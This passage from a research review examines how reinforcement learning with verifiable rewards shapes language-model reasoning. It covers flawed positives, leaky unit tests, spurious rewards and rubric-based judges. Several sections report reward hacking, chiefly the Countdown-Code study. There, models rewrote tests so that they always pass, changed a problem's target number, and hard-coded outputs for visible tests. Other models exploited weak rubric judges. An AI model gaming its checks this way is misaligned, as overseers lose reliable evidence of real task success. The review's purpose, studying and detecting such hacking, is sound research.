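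Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,000 problems. In a blind human audit of 100 problems, 18% of its solutions with correct answers had unsound reasoning, compared with 32% after ordinary GRPO. Reasoning can therefore be made sounder without a stronger judge. The effect on accuracy is less clear. In the first run, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 55.5%, compared with 49.5% for GRPO. Over three runs, the averages were 53.4% and 51.6%, and individual runs varied by about two points around them. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 76.1% and 74.7%. The smaller model's gain fell from 6 points to less than 2 when the runs were repeated, which is a good reason for caution about FAPO's unrepeated results.

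Accuracy can also rise without sounder reasoning. In the audit by Son and colleagues, DRA-GRPO, which favours responses that differ from the rest of the group, had the highest rate of unsound solutions (37%). Its average accuracy was 54.0%, well above that of GRPO in their first run, although most of DRA-GRPO's scores come from other researchers' tests. Penalising flawed positives probably improves reasoning and may improve accuracy a little, but it is unknown how much of FAPO's gain comes from this.

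### A preregistered test of leaky unit tests

A gap in a set of unit tests rewards the same wrong programs every time, unlike the random reversals that Plesner and colleagues studied. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of such gaps in a widely used dataset. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the design and the criteria for judging the result before collecting the data.

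The MBPP dataset consists of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 automatically generated tests per task. One arm of the experiment rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the added tests instead. Both arms used the same 250 training tasks, random seeds and settings, including GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Zhang ran each arm five times for 400 steps with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, then repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

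With the Qwen model, the average training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher under the original tests. Both arms were also scored with extra tests on 292 tasks that the model had not trained on, and the arm trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower (90% interval: 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower). Zhang had decided in advance to treat a loss below 1.5 points as acceptable, and all three model families met this criterion.

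The result rules out a large loss of accuracy, but training raised accuracy on the new tasks by only about two points in either arm. The interval is still consistent with the weak tests having reduced that improvement by more than a third.

The extra tests are also imperfect, which makes the original ones look worse than they are. After two small checks showed that quick labels were unreliable, Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of the Qwen model's programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6% were wrong (95% interval: 36% to 61%). The figure was 69% in the first version of the review and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. In one task, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. Because of a bug in the reference solution, 48 of the task's 102 extra tests require a wrong answer, such as 0 for "Aaa".

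About 15% of the programs rewarded under the original tests failed the extra tests, but roughly 7% were actually wrong, because the extra tests sometimes rejected correct programs. These false rejections may have lowered the accuracy of the arm trained with the extra tests, so a comparison with a perfect verifier might have shown a larger loss of accuracy.

Averages can hide damage to particular tasks. On 47 new tasks where the original tests were known to be weak, the Qwen model trained on those tests scored 1.6 points lower than the one trained on the extra tests. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the total gap, and Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data. The difference was reversed for the DeepSeek model and inconclusive for the Llama model.

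### Why the wrong programs didn't spread

Zhang argues that the weak tests selected errors the models already made, and that training did not teach the models to exploit the tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained models and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. That share predicted well which tasks would later reward faulty programs (a rank correlation of 0.80 for Qwen). Zhang also examined 11 cases in which the tests kept accepting a characteristic wrong output, and in nine of them that output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted programs as among the trained models'.

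The models also showed no sign of learning to write wrong programs that earned rewards. In the Qwen runs, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On the task that produced the most wrong programs, the 55 that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none.

Training did sometimes favor such programs. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so these programs received all the positive advantage. This had little effect, perhaps partly because the model seldom saw the same task again. The reported totals imply 16 programs per step, or two tasks, so each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times in 400 steps. An error that worked on one task had few chances to be reinforced, and learning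 it would not help on the next task.

In a second preregistered experiment, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, with three runs per arm, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but the Llama result is weaker because the test had about a 63% chance of missing a four-point rise over the whole run. All of this evidence comes from small models and short tasks, and Zhang doesn't claim the finding extends to larger models or much longer training.

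### Cheating inherited from fine-tuning

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that could alter the tests, unlike those in Zhang's experiment. Each problem gives a few numbers, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the model must combine them to reach a target, such as 57, using each number once. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can earn the reward by rewriting the test. A separate program measures the true reward.

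The researchers created this loophole on purpose, but the examples of cheating arose by accident. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini to write about 16,000 solutions for fine-tuning smaller models. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally changed the test to accept anything. The researchers kept every solution that passed its test, as is common practice, so these examples stayed in and made up 1.2% of the final 15,599 solutions, or a little under 200.

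Without fine-tuning on data that included a small number of cheating examples, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, cheated in 80% to 90% of their responses at the peak, and their true reward fell, which meets the strict definition of reward hacking. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78. The cheating examples therefore very probably caused the cheating and the fall in true reward in that model.

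The examples also influenced how the models cheated. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B replaced the test with one that always passes. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the problem instead. When it couldn't make 57 from the four numbers above, it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after fine-tuning, and Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time. But when Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on just 2,000 solutions with a higher share of cheating, it went on to cheat about 80% of the time, even when only 100 of the solutions (5%) contained cheating. The original data had more cheating examples but a lower concentration of them, so concentration seems to have mattered more than number.

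The cheating also carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's test-passing solutions that relied on cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. In one problem, the task was to find the largest proper divisor of a number. The visible tests used only the primes 3 and 7, and the trained model wrote a program that always returns 1. GPT-5-nano identified the cheating, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

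Telling the model not to alter the test reduced cheating but also hurt honest performance. When the instruction was worded strictly, the true reward fell to zero. Lowering the reward for solutions with detected tampering worked better. Cheating fell below 20%, and the true reward kept improving. All the cheating in these experiments was obvious and took place within a single response, so it was easy to detect.

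### What makes a flawed reward harmful

The share of wrongly rewarded responses doesn't explain why the effects on accuracy differed between these experiments. Cheating made up only 1.2% of the fine-tuning data in Countdown-Code, yet the true reward collapsed in two models. About 15% of the rewarded programs in Zhang's Qwen runs failed the extra tests, with no measurable loss in accuracy. In ordinary mathematics training, about 30% of the correct answers came from flawed reasoning, and accuracy still rose, though probably by less than it could have.

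Gupta and Joshi emphasize whether the model can find and reproduce an error, but in these experiments the number of problems on which the same behaviour works also seems to matter. Rewriting the test succeeds on every problem in Countdown-Code. A program with a particular bug earns a reward only on a task whose tests miss that bug. Guessing and skipping steps fall in between, because a model can try them on any problem but they often fail. As the model improves, GRPO should start to discourage guessing, but it should never discourage a method that always succeeds.

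How easily a model can earn rewards honestly matters too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models returned to a failed hack most readily when they had few other ways to earn the reward. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini and the smaller models often cheated after failing to find a solution. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the cheating, however, because Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B also gave up on problems they had previously solved honestly.

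These comparisons involve different models, tasks and lengths of training, so they can't establish which difference matters most. The harmless result also came from the smallest models. A larger model might discover a habit that weak tests reward on many tasks, such as writing the expected outputs of visible tests directly into the program. The Qwen models from Countdown-Code did this on HumanEval. Zhang's experiment can't show how likely models are to learn this habit in ordinary training at a larger scale.

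## Whether the reasoning improves along with the answers

When a model's accuracy rises during training, its written reasoning may have improved in any of three ways. More of it may be valid, the answer may depend on it more, or a reader may find it easier to recover the answer from it. Reasoning can have some of these properties without the others. A model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the 6s may depend entirely on that invalid step, and a reader who follows the step will get the same answer. A model can also recall an answer and write a valid proof that had no effect on it. Accuracy has risen in experiments where the reward was assigned at random, so a higher score doesn't show that the reward carried any information about correctness.

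### Solving problems more often or solving more problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the tests included six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

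Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts before RLVR. Afterward, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 40%, while pass@64 falls from over 99% to 50%. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that learning from a stronger model's solutions could widen that range.

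A large k also makes a model more likely to reach the right answer by luck. A model that guessed at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would score 64% on pass@1024. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The untrained model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the untrained model had a valid derivation for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The untrained models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every unit test.

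Other groups have found that training can extend a model's range. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, a project in which RLVR improved pass@k for k up to 1,024 and the trained model kept its lead on a recent programming benchmark. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

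### Counting only attempts with sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that GRPO favours sound reasoning when it succeeds more often than flawed reasoning, argue that pass@k is the wrong measure. Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If a model writes n responses to a problem and d of them meet both conditions, then

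CoT-pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. Suppose three of eight responses have the correct answer, but only one has sound reasoning. For k = 4, ordinary pass@k is 93% and CoT-pass@k is 50%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, for values of k up to 1,024. They used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, to judge each solution three times. They report results under three rules, which require one, a majority or all of the checks to approve the reasoning.

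On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the untrained model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model led on CoT-pass@k at every value of k. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data was collected. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC, where the untrained model soon found sound solutions. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's physics content and free-form answers. The model had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

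One of their examples shows how a flawed solution can inflate pass@k. The problem is to find the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that every blue vertex lands where a red one was. The untrained model counted 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with zero to four blue vertices. The correct counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22. Both lists add up to 115, so the final answer was right even though three of the five counts were wrong.

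To see when the reasoning improved, Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the start and kept rising, on both easy and hard training problems. CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 steps. But progress was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier problems correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

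This result conflicts with Ding and colleagues' finding that the share of flawed positives stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. They trained a smaller model and used a different judge, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. In both experiments, however, the number of sound solutions increased.

### How much depends on the judge

When a model makes many attempts at a problem, even a good judge can wrongly count the problem as soundly solved. Suppose 1% of the attempts reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, none reach it through sound reasoning, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of the flawed ones. Over 1,024 attempts, there is a 40% chance that the problem counts as soundly solved. If all three checks must approve and their errors are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But three checks of the same text by the same model are likely to share errors, so the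 real chance is higher.

If the judge wrongly approves flawed solutions, that mostly helps the untrained model, which produces more of them, so such errors can't explain the trained model's lead. The lead could come from the judge wrongly rejecting sound solutions. The judge's instructions treat missing steps as errors, which would count against the untrained model if it tends to write shorter solutions. The judge also went through reasoning training and may rate solutions in that style more highly.

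Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and acknowledge that it makes mistakes. Their published cases are mostly flawed solutions by the untrained model, which show that the judge can catch real errors but not how often it rejects sound solutions from either model. When Mang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger judge, about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. A blind human comparison of solutions from both models would be much better evidence.

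The two groups do conflict on AIME 2024. At large k, CoT-pass@k measures what Yue and colleagues checked by reading solutions, and they found no advantage for the trained model. However, they read solutions to only a handful of AIME problems, too few to settle the disagreement. The groups disagree less at small k, where both find that training makes a correct solution more likely in a single attempt. For someone who wants one good solution, this improvement matters more than what a model could find in a thousand attempts.

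### Measuring the role of the written reasoning

Neither form of pass@k can measure whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, from April 2026, introduces a measure for this and a second for whether a reader could recover the answer from that reasoning.

The first, causal importance of reasoning, cuts the reasoning off after each token and forces the model to answer. At each cut, the researchers record the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave. They compare this with its probability after the full reasoning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The score is the average over all the cuts:

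causal importance = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of reasoning tokens, and pₖ is the probability of the answer after k of them. Suppose the answer's probability is 10% during the first half of the reasoning and 90% during the second. With logarithms to base 2, each cut in the first half has a divergence of 0.53, and the score is 0.27. If the probability is 90% throughout, the score is zero.

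The score also depends on where the decisive step comes. If the probability jumps from 10% to 90% after the first tenth of the text, and the rest only checks the result, the score is 0.05. So a low score can mean that the model reached its answer early in its reasoning, rather than that it ignored the reasoning.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, uses GPT-4o-mini as a reader. The researchers delete any exact statement of the answer from the reasoning, then have the reader answer by following what remains, once with the original question and once without. Sufficiency is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Replacing the reader with GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly the same results. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is lenient, because reasoning can score 1 without containing every necessary step.

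### What RLVR changed

The researchers used GRPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on 40 ReasoningGym tasks, including small Sudoku grids, matrix operations, word sorting and geometry. They chose tasks that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could sometimes solve, and trained on 20,000 examples of each.

For that model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Scores that started low seldom improved. On a matrix task, the reasoning shrank to a restatement of the required operations, without any intermediate matrices. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, the Llama model's reasoning ended up as "reasoning process here", placeholder text from its prompt.

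To check whether the models needed this reasoning, the researchers trained them again to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote reasoning were 5 points less accurate on average than those that answered immediately. On tasks where at least one score was high, they were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is stronger evidence than the causal importance score alone, because it doesn't depend on where in the text the model settles on its answer.

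Causal importance and sufficiency fell on some tasks, but both reliably rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the hardest level of MATH, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by only 45 points there, from 11% to 56%, so the size of the gain is probably not what matters most. The researchers suggest that harder problems require intermediate reasoning, so the model has to improve its reasoning to earn the reward. Switching to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation, left the reasoning much the same on five tasks, so those divisions are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

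The MATH experiment also shows why validity needs a separate test. The paper presents a longer solution from the trained model as an example of clearer reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which has the same area. The calculation is easy to follow and gives the correct answer, but it uses the wrong shape.

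These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, who measured validity in a much larger model on competition problems. Each experiment's measure improved on hard mathematics. The decline in the experiment with smaller models came mostly from puzzles that those models could learn to answer without writing anything useful.

### Fine-tuning first and adding rewards

A model might write poor reasoning because it can't produce anything better, in which case a few examples could help. The researchers took eight tasks with scores near zero and collected worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on the reasoning in these solutions, without training it on the final answers, and then applied GRPO. The scores at the end were approximately as follows:

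| Worked solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. So outcome rewards can preserve and strengthen useful reasoning once a model starts producing it. But the examples also taught the model methods for these tasks, so the gain in accuracy doesn't come only from better use of what it already knew.

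The other remedy was to add one of the two scores to the outcome reward. Training on either score generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The model might have raised its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, since the reader model could then solve the problem itself. The researchers tested for this by also deleting paraphrases of the question, and sufficiency still improved. Three more runs with the causal importance reward again matched the accuracy of outcome-only training, but the researchers did not repeat the sufficiency experiment because of the cost of the reader model.

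Neither added reward measures whether the reasoning is valid. The best weight for each was 1, so a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earned as much as a right answer with insufficient reasoning. In one response from the model trained for sufficiency, the reasoning had become more specific but was still incorrect. Asked for the fewest swaps that make a string of 1s and 0s alternate, the model calculated that each of two patterns needed 10 swaps, then gave the minimum as −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

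### Improvement from a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with various others. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
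| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The coin flip is the clearest test because it accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. Its Youden's index is therefore zero, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts no systematic improvement. The gain can't be explained by the fact alone that most of the rewarded responses were correct, because most of the penalised ones would then be correct too, and the advantages would cancel out on average.

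The effect was much weaker elsewhere. The Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. On AIME 2025, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B couldn't have seen, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained Python code, which it could not run. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to 95.6%. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, or nearly half the gain. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

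### Clipping, contamination or a capable model

It remains unclear why random rewards would strengthen a useful habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping in the February 2026 version of their paper. Random advantages push a token's probability up as often as down. With a clipping limit of 20%, only downward pushes have an effect once the probability has risen by more than 20%, and only upward pushes have an effect once it has fallen by more than 20%. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, so clipping can only block downward pushes on it, and this favours what the model already does most.

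Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison isn't decisive, because random changes tend to cancel out over many updates while a bias accumulates. A bias one-seventeenth as large would match their combined effect after about 290 updates if it always pointed the same way. Their stronger evidence is that accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it.

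This conflicts with the results of Shao and colleagues, who saw no such improvement in their main runs without clipping. However, their further runs without clipping varied widely and could end up better or worse by chance. The two groups also used different prompts, and this model is very sensitive to the prompt.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, favour contamination as the explanation, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed many of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. On a benchmark released in May 2025, it answered only 2% of the incomplete problems correctly. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, random rewards gave unstable and at most marginal gains,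 and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. The official chat format also lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500, which means that much of the apparent learning on that benchmark was adaptation to the format.

Chen and colleagues propose that capable models benefit from random rewards because fewer of their responses are wrong, so the rewards reinforce fewer errors. They found gains in a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but no comparable gains in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The Llama gains suggest that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but they don't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues note signs of it on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1.

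Their formula explains less than they claim. If c of 16 responses are correct, a perfect verifier gives the correct ones a total reward of c(16 − c)/16 above the group mean. If a coin flip decides the rewards instead, the expected total is zero, so on average that whole amount is lost, however capable the model is. The amount lost is also the same with 2 correct responses as with 14. The formula may help explain why capable models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why they would improve.

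Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this explanation directly with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, a later stage with more selective data. Each checkpoint trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination. The test problems were synthetic, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

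| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Initial accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical responses and rewards, so the number of errors rewarded by chance can't fully explain the gains. Contamination can't fully explain them either, because the problems were new. Mao and colleagues argue that random training can bring out abilities a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a later checkpoint still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems.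 Without that instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

The best runs make random rewards look more dependable than they are. In the second row of the table, one run gained 66.5 points, which means the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses information about correctness, which the random reward doesn't contain. This may partly explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit for OLMo2, though they also used different problems.

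Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. More than one explanation could also hold at once, since a model might already have memorised answers, code reasoning and familiarity with a format, and training could bring out any of them. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends adding a spurious-reward run as a control when testing a new training method. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with rewards assigned by coin flip, it came within 7.7 points of the result with correct rewards on MATH-500, so a method's reward may contribute nothing to a 20-point gain there. A useful control needs several random-reward runs, because their results vary so much, and a benchmark newer than the model.

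## Rewards that also judge the reasoning

A reward that covers the reasoning can penalize a bad derivation that ends in the right answer, but it needs a judge, which is nearly always another model. The model being trained can then earn more reward by reasoning better or by writing whatever the judge overrates. Recent experiments include clear cases of both.

### Marking solutions against a rubric

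In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues sorted flawed positives into six types and built a reward to penalise them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem. It worked from a sample rubric for proving that four given points form a square, which gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for verifying the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal can't get full marks, because the shape might be a rhombus. Each rubric has to suit any valid method, and its criteria must describe something a marker can observe, such as writing the distance formula correctly.

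Gemini then scored sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a four-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce those scores. The smaller model's score, divided by 10, replaced the answer check as the reward for a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base. The other PPO settings were the same as for the outcome-trained model. This reward can give partial credit to a promising solution with a wrong answer and take marks off a right answer with a missing argument.

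The rubric-trained model did better on all four mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, verified pass@1024, which counts only correct solutions that Gemini rated as sound, rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Ordinary pass@1024 rose too, from about 58% to 84%. Among the problems with at least one correct answer, the share without a verified solution fell from 54% to 25%.

The mix of faults also changed. Miracle steps, in which the right answer appears without justification, fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer and contained more checks. In the reflection problem that the outcome-trained model solved by luck, the rubric-trained model showed that applying the process twice returns any point to its original position. It then made an arithmetic slip in an unnecessary check,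 so the solution still counted as a flawed positive.

The method requires a strong model to write the rubrics and a second model to grade every rollout. Yuan and colleagues also removed about a tenth of the training problems because Gemini's answers did not match the answer key, which limits the method to problems that a stronger model can already solve.

### One model in every role

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the marker's training data and judged the results. A model that had only learned to write solutions that Gemini rates highly would therefore look better in this evaluation. Human checks rule out the simplest form of bias towards the rubric-trained model, because Gemini wrongly flagged 17% of that model's sound solutions and 16% of the outcome-trained model's. The final evaluation also used a general prompt about reasoning errors instead of the problem-specific rubrics.

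But the same human labels suggest a much smaller improvement than the headline figures. With four attempts per question from each model, annotators found 251 sound solutions by the outcome-trained model and 304 by the rubric-trained one, a rise of about a fifth. Among correct answers, 38% of the outcome-trained model's and 33% of the rubric-trained model's had flawed reasoning, a difference that chance could explain. The rubric reward clearly increased the number of sound solutions, but these labels don't show that it made a given correct answer much more trustworthy.

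Pass@1024 magnifies small changes on hard problems. If a model's chance of a sound solution rises from 0.01% to 0.2% per attempt, its chance of at least one in 1,024 attempts rises from 10% to 87%. The 71% figure leaves out flawed solutions that received full rubric marks from Gemini, on the grounds that the reward could not have corrected them, but a model that exploited the rubric would produce such solutions. The smaller marker also made mistakes, as 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

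### Exploitation that grows during training

Yuan and colleagues trained for only 200 steps and did not track whether their model was learning to exploit the marker. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this for medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and based the reward on the weighted share of rubric criteria that a judge model marked as met. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

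Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and counted those that three frontier models unanimously rejected:

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are shares of new credits, so they don't mean that 65% of all credits were wrong. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support the finding. The model's score peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but it kept improving with the strong judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge just as much, but each setting had only one training run.

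Most of the errors were ordinary marking mistakes. A judge might give credit for only one of two required facts, infer a claim that the response never made, or accept a related concept in place of the required one. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the model was producing more responses that triggered the same mistakes.

A stronger judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, frontier models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% covered errors and unwanted content. The model could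 therefore raise its score by adding material, even if some of it was false.

To detect exploitation during training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between their scores suggests hacking, whereas a constant gap may reflect a difference in strictness. A short run may end before the model starts to exploit a flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi planted eight biases in rubric judges and report that models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

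### A process reward model as the whole reward

Scoring individual steps can also replace one exploitable reward with another. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) multiplied a process reward model's step scores to get a reward for the whole response. For example, three steps scored at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would earn 0.36. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH with this reward and no answer check. Its accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems was 31.16%, compared with 71.11% after ordinary GRPO.

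On hard problems, the process reward rose quickly during training while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. Wrong responses with high scores tended to be longer, contain more steps and repeat certain stylistic words. The process reward model also gave low scores to many correct solutions on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case, in which rephrasing a model's responses removed 43% of its gain in process reward.

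### Consulting the process reward only after total failure

VeriGate uses the process reward model's step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong, since outcome rewards then provide no training signal. If some answers pass and others fail, training is the same as ordinary GRPO, and if all pass, there is no update. Groups with no correct answer are common. Before training, the smaller Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH prompts, and after one pass of GRPO it still failed every attempt on 39.9%.

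For each step in a failed group, VeriGate adds that step's score to the scores of all later steps in the response. It then subtracts the average of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in the step gets the result as its advantage, so an early step gets a higher advantage if the steps after it score well.

Agrawal and colleagues compared several versions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

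| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% | n/a |
| Process reward only, multiplied | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Multiplied process reward, used only in failed groups | 26.7% | n/a |
| VeriGate's step advantages in every group | 21.7% | n/a |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

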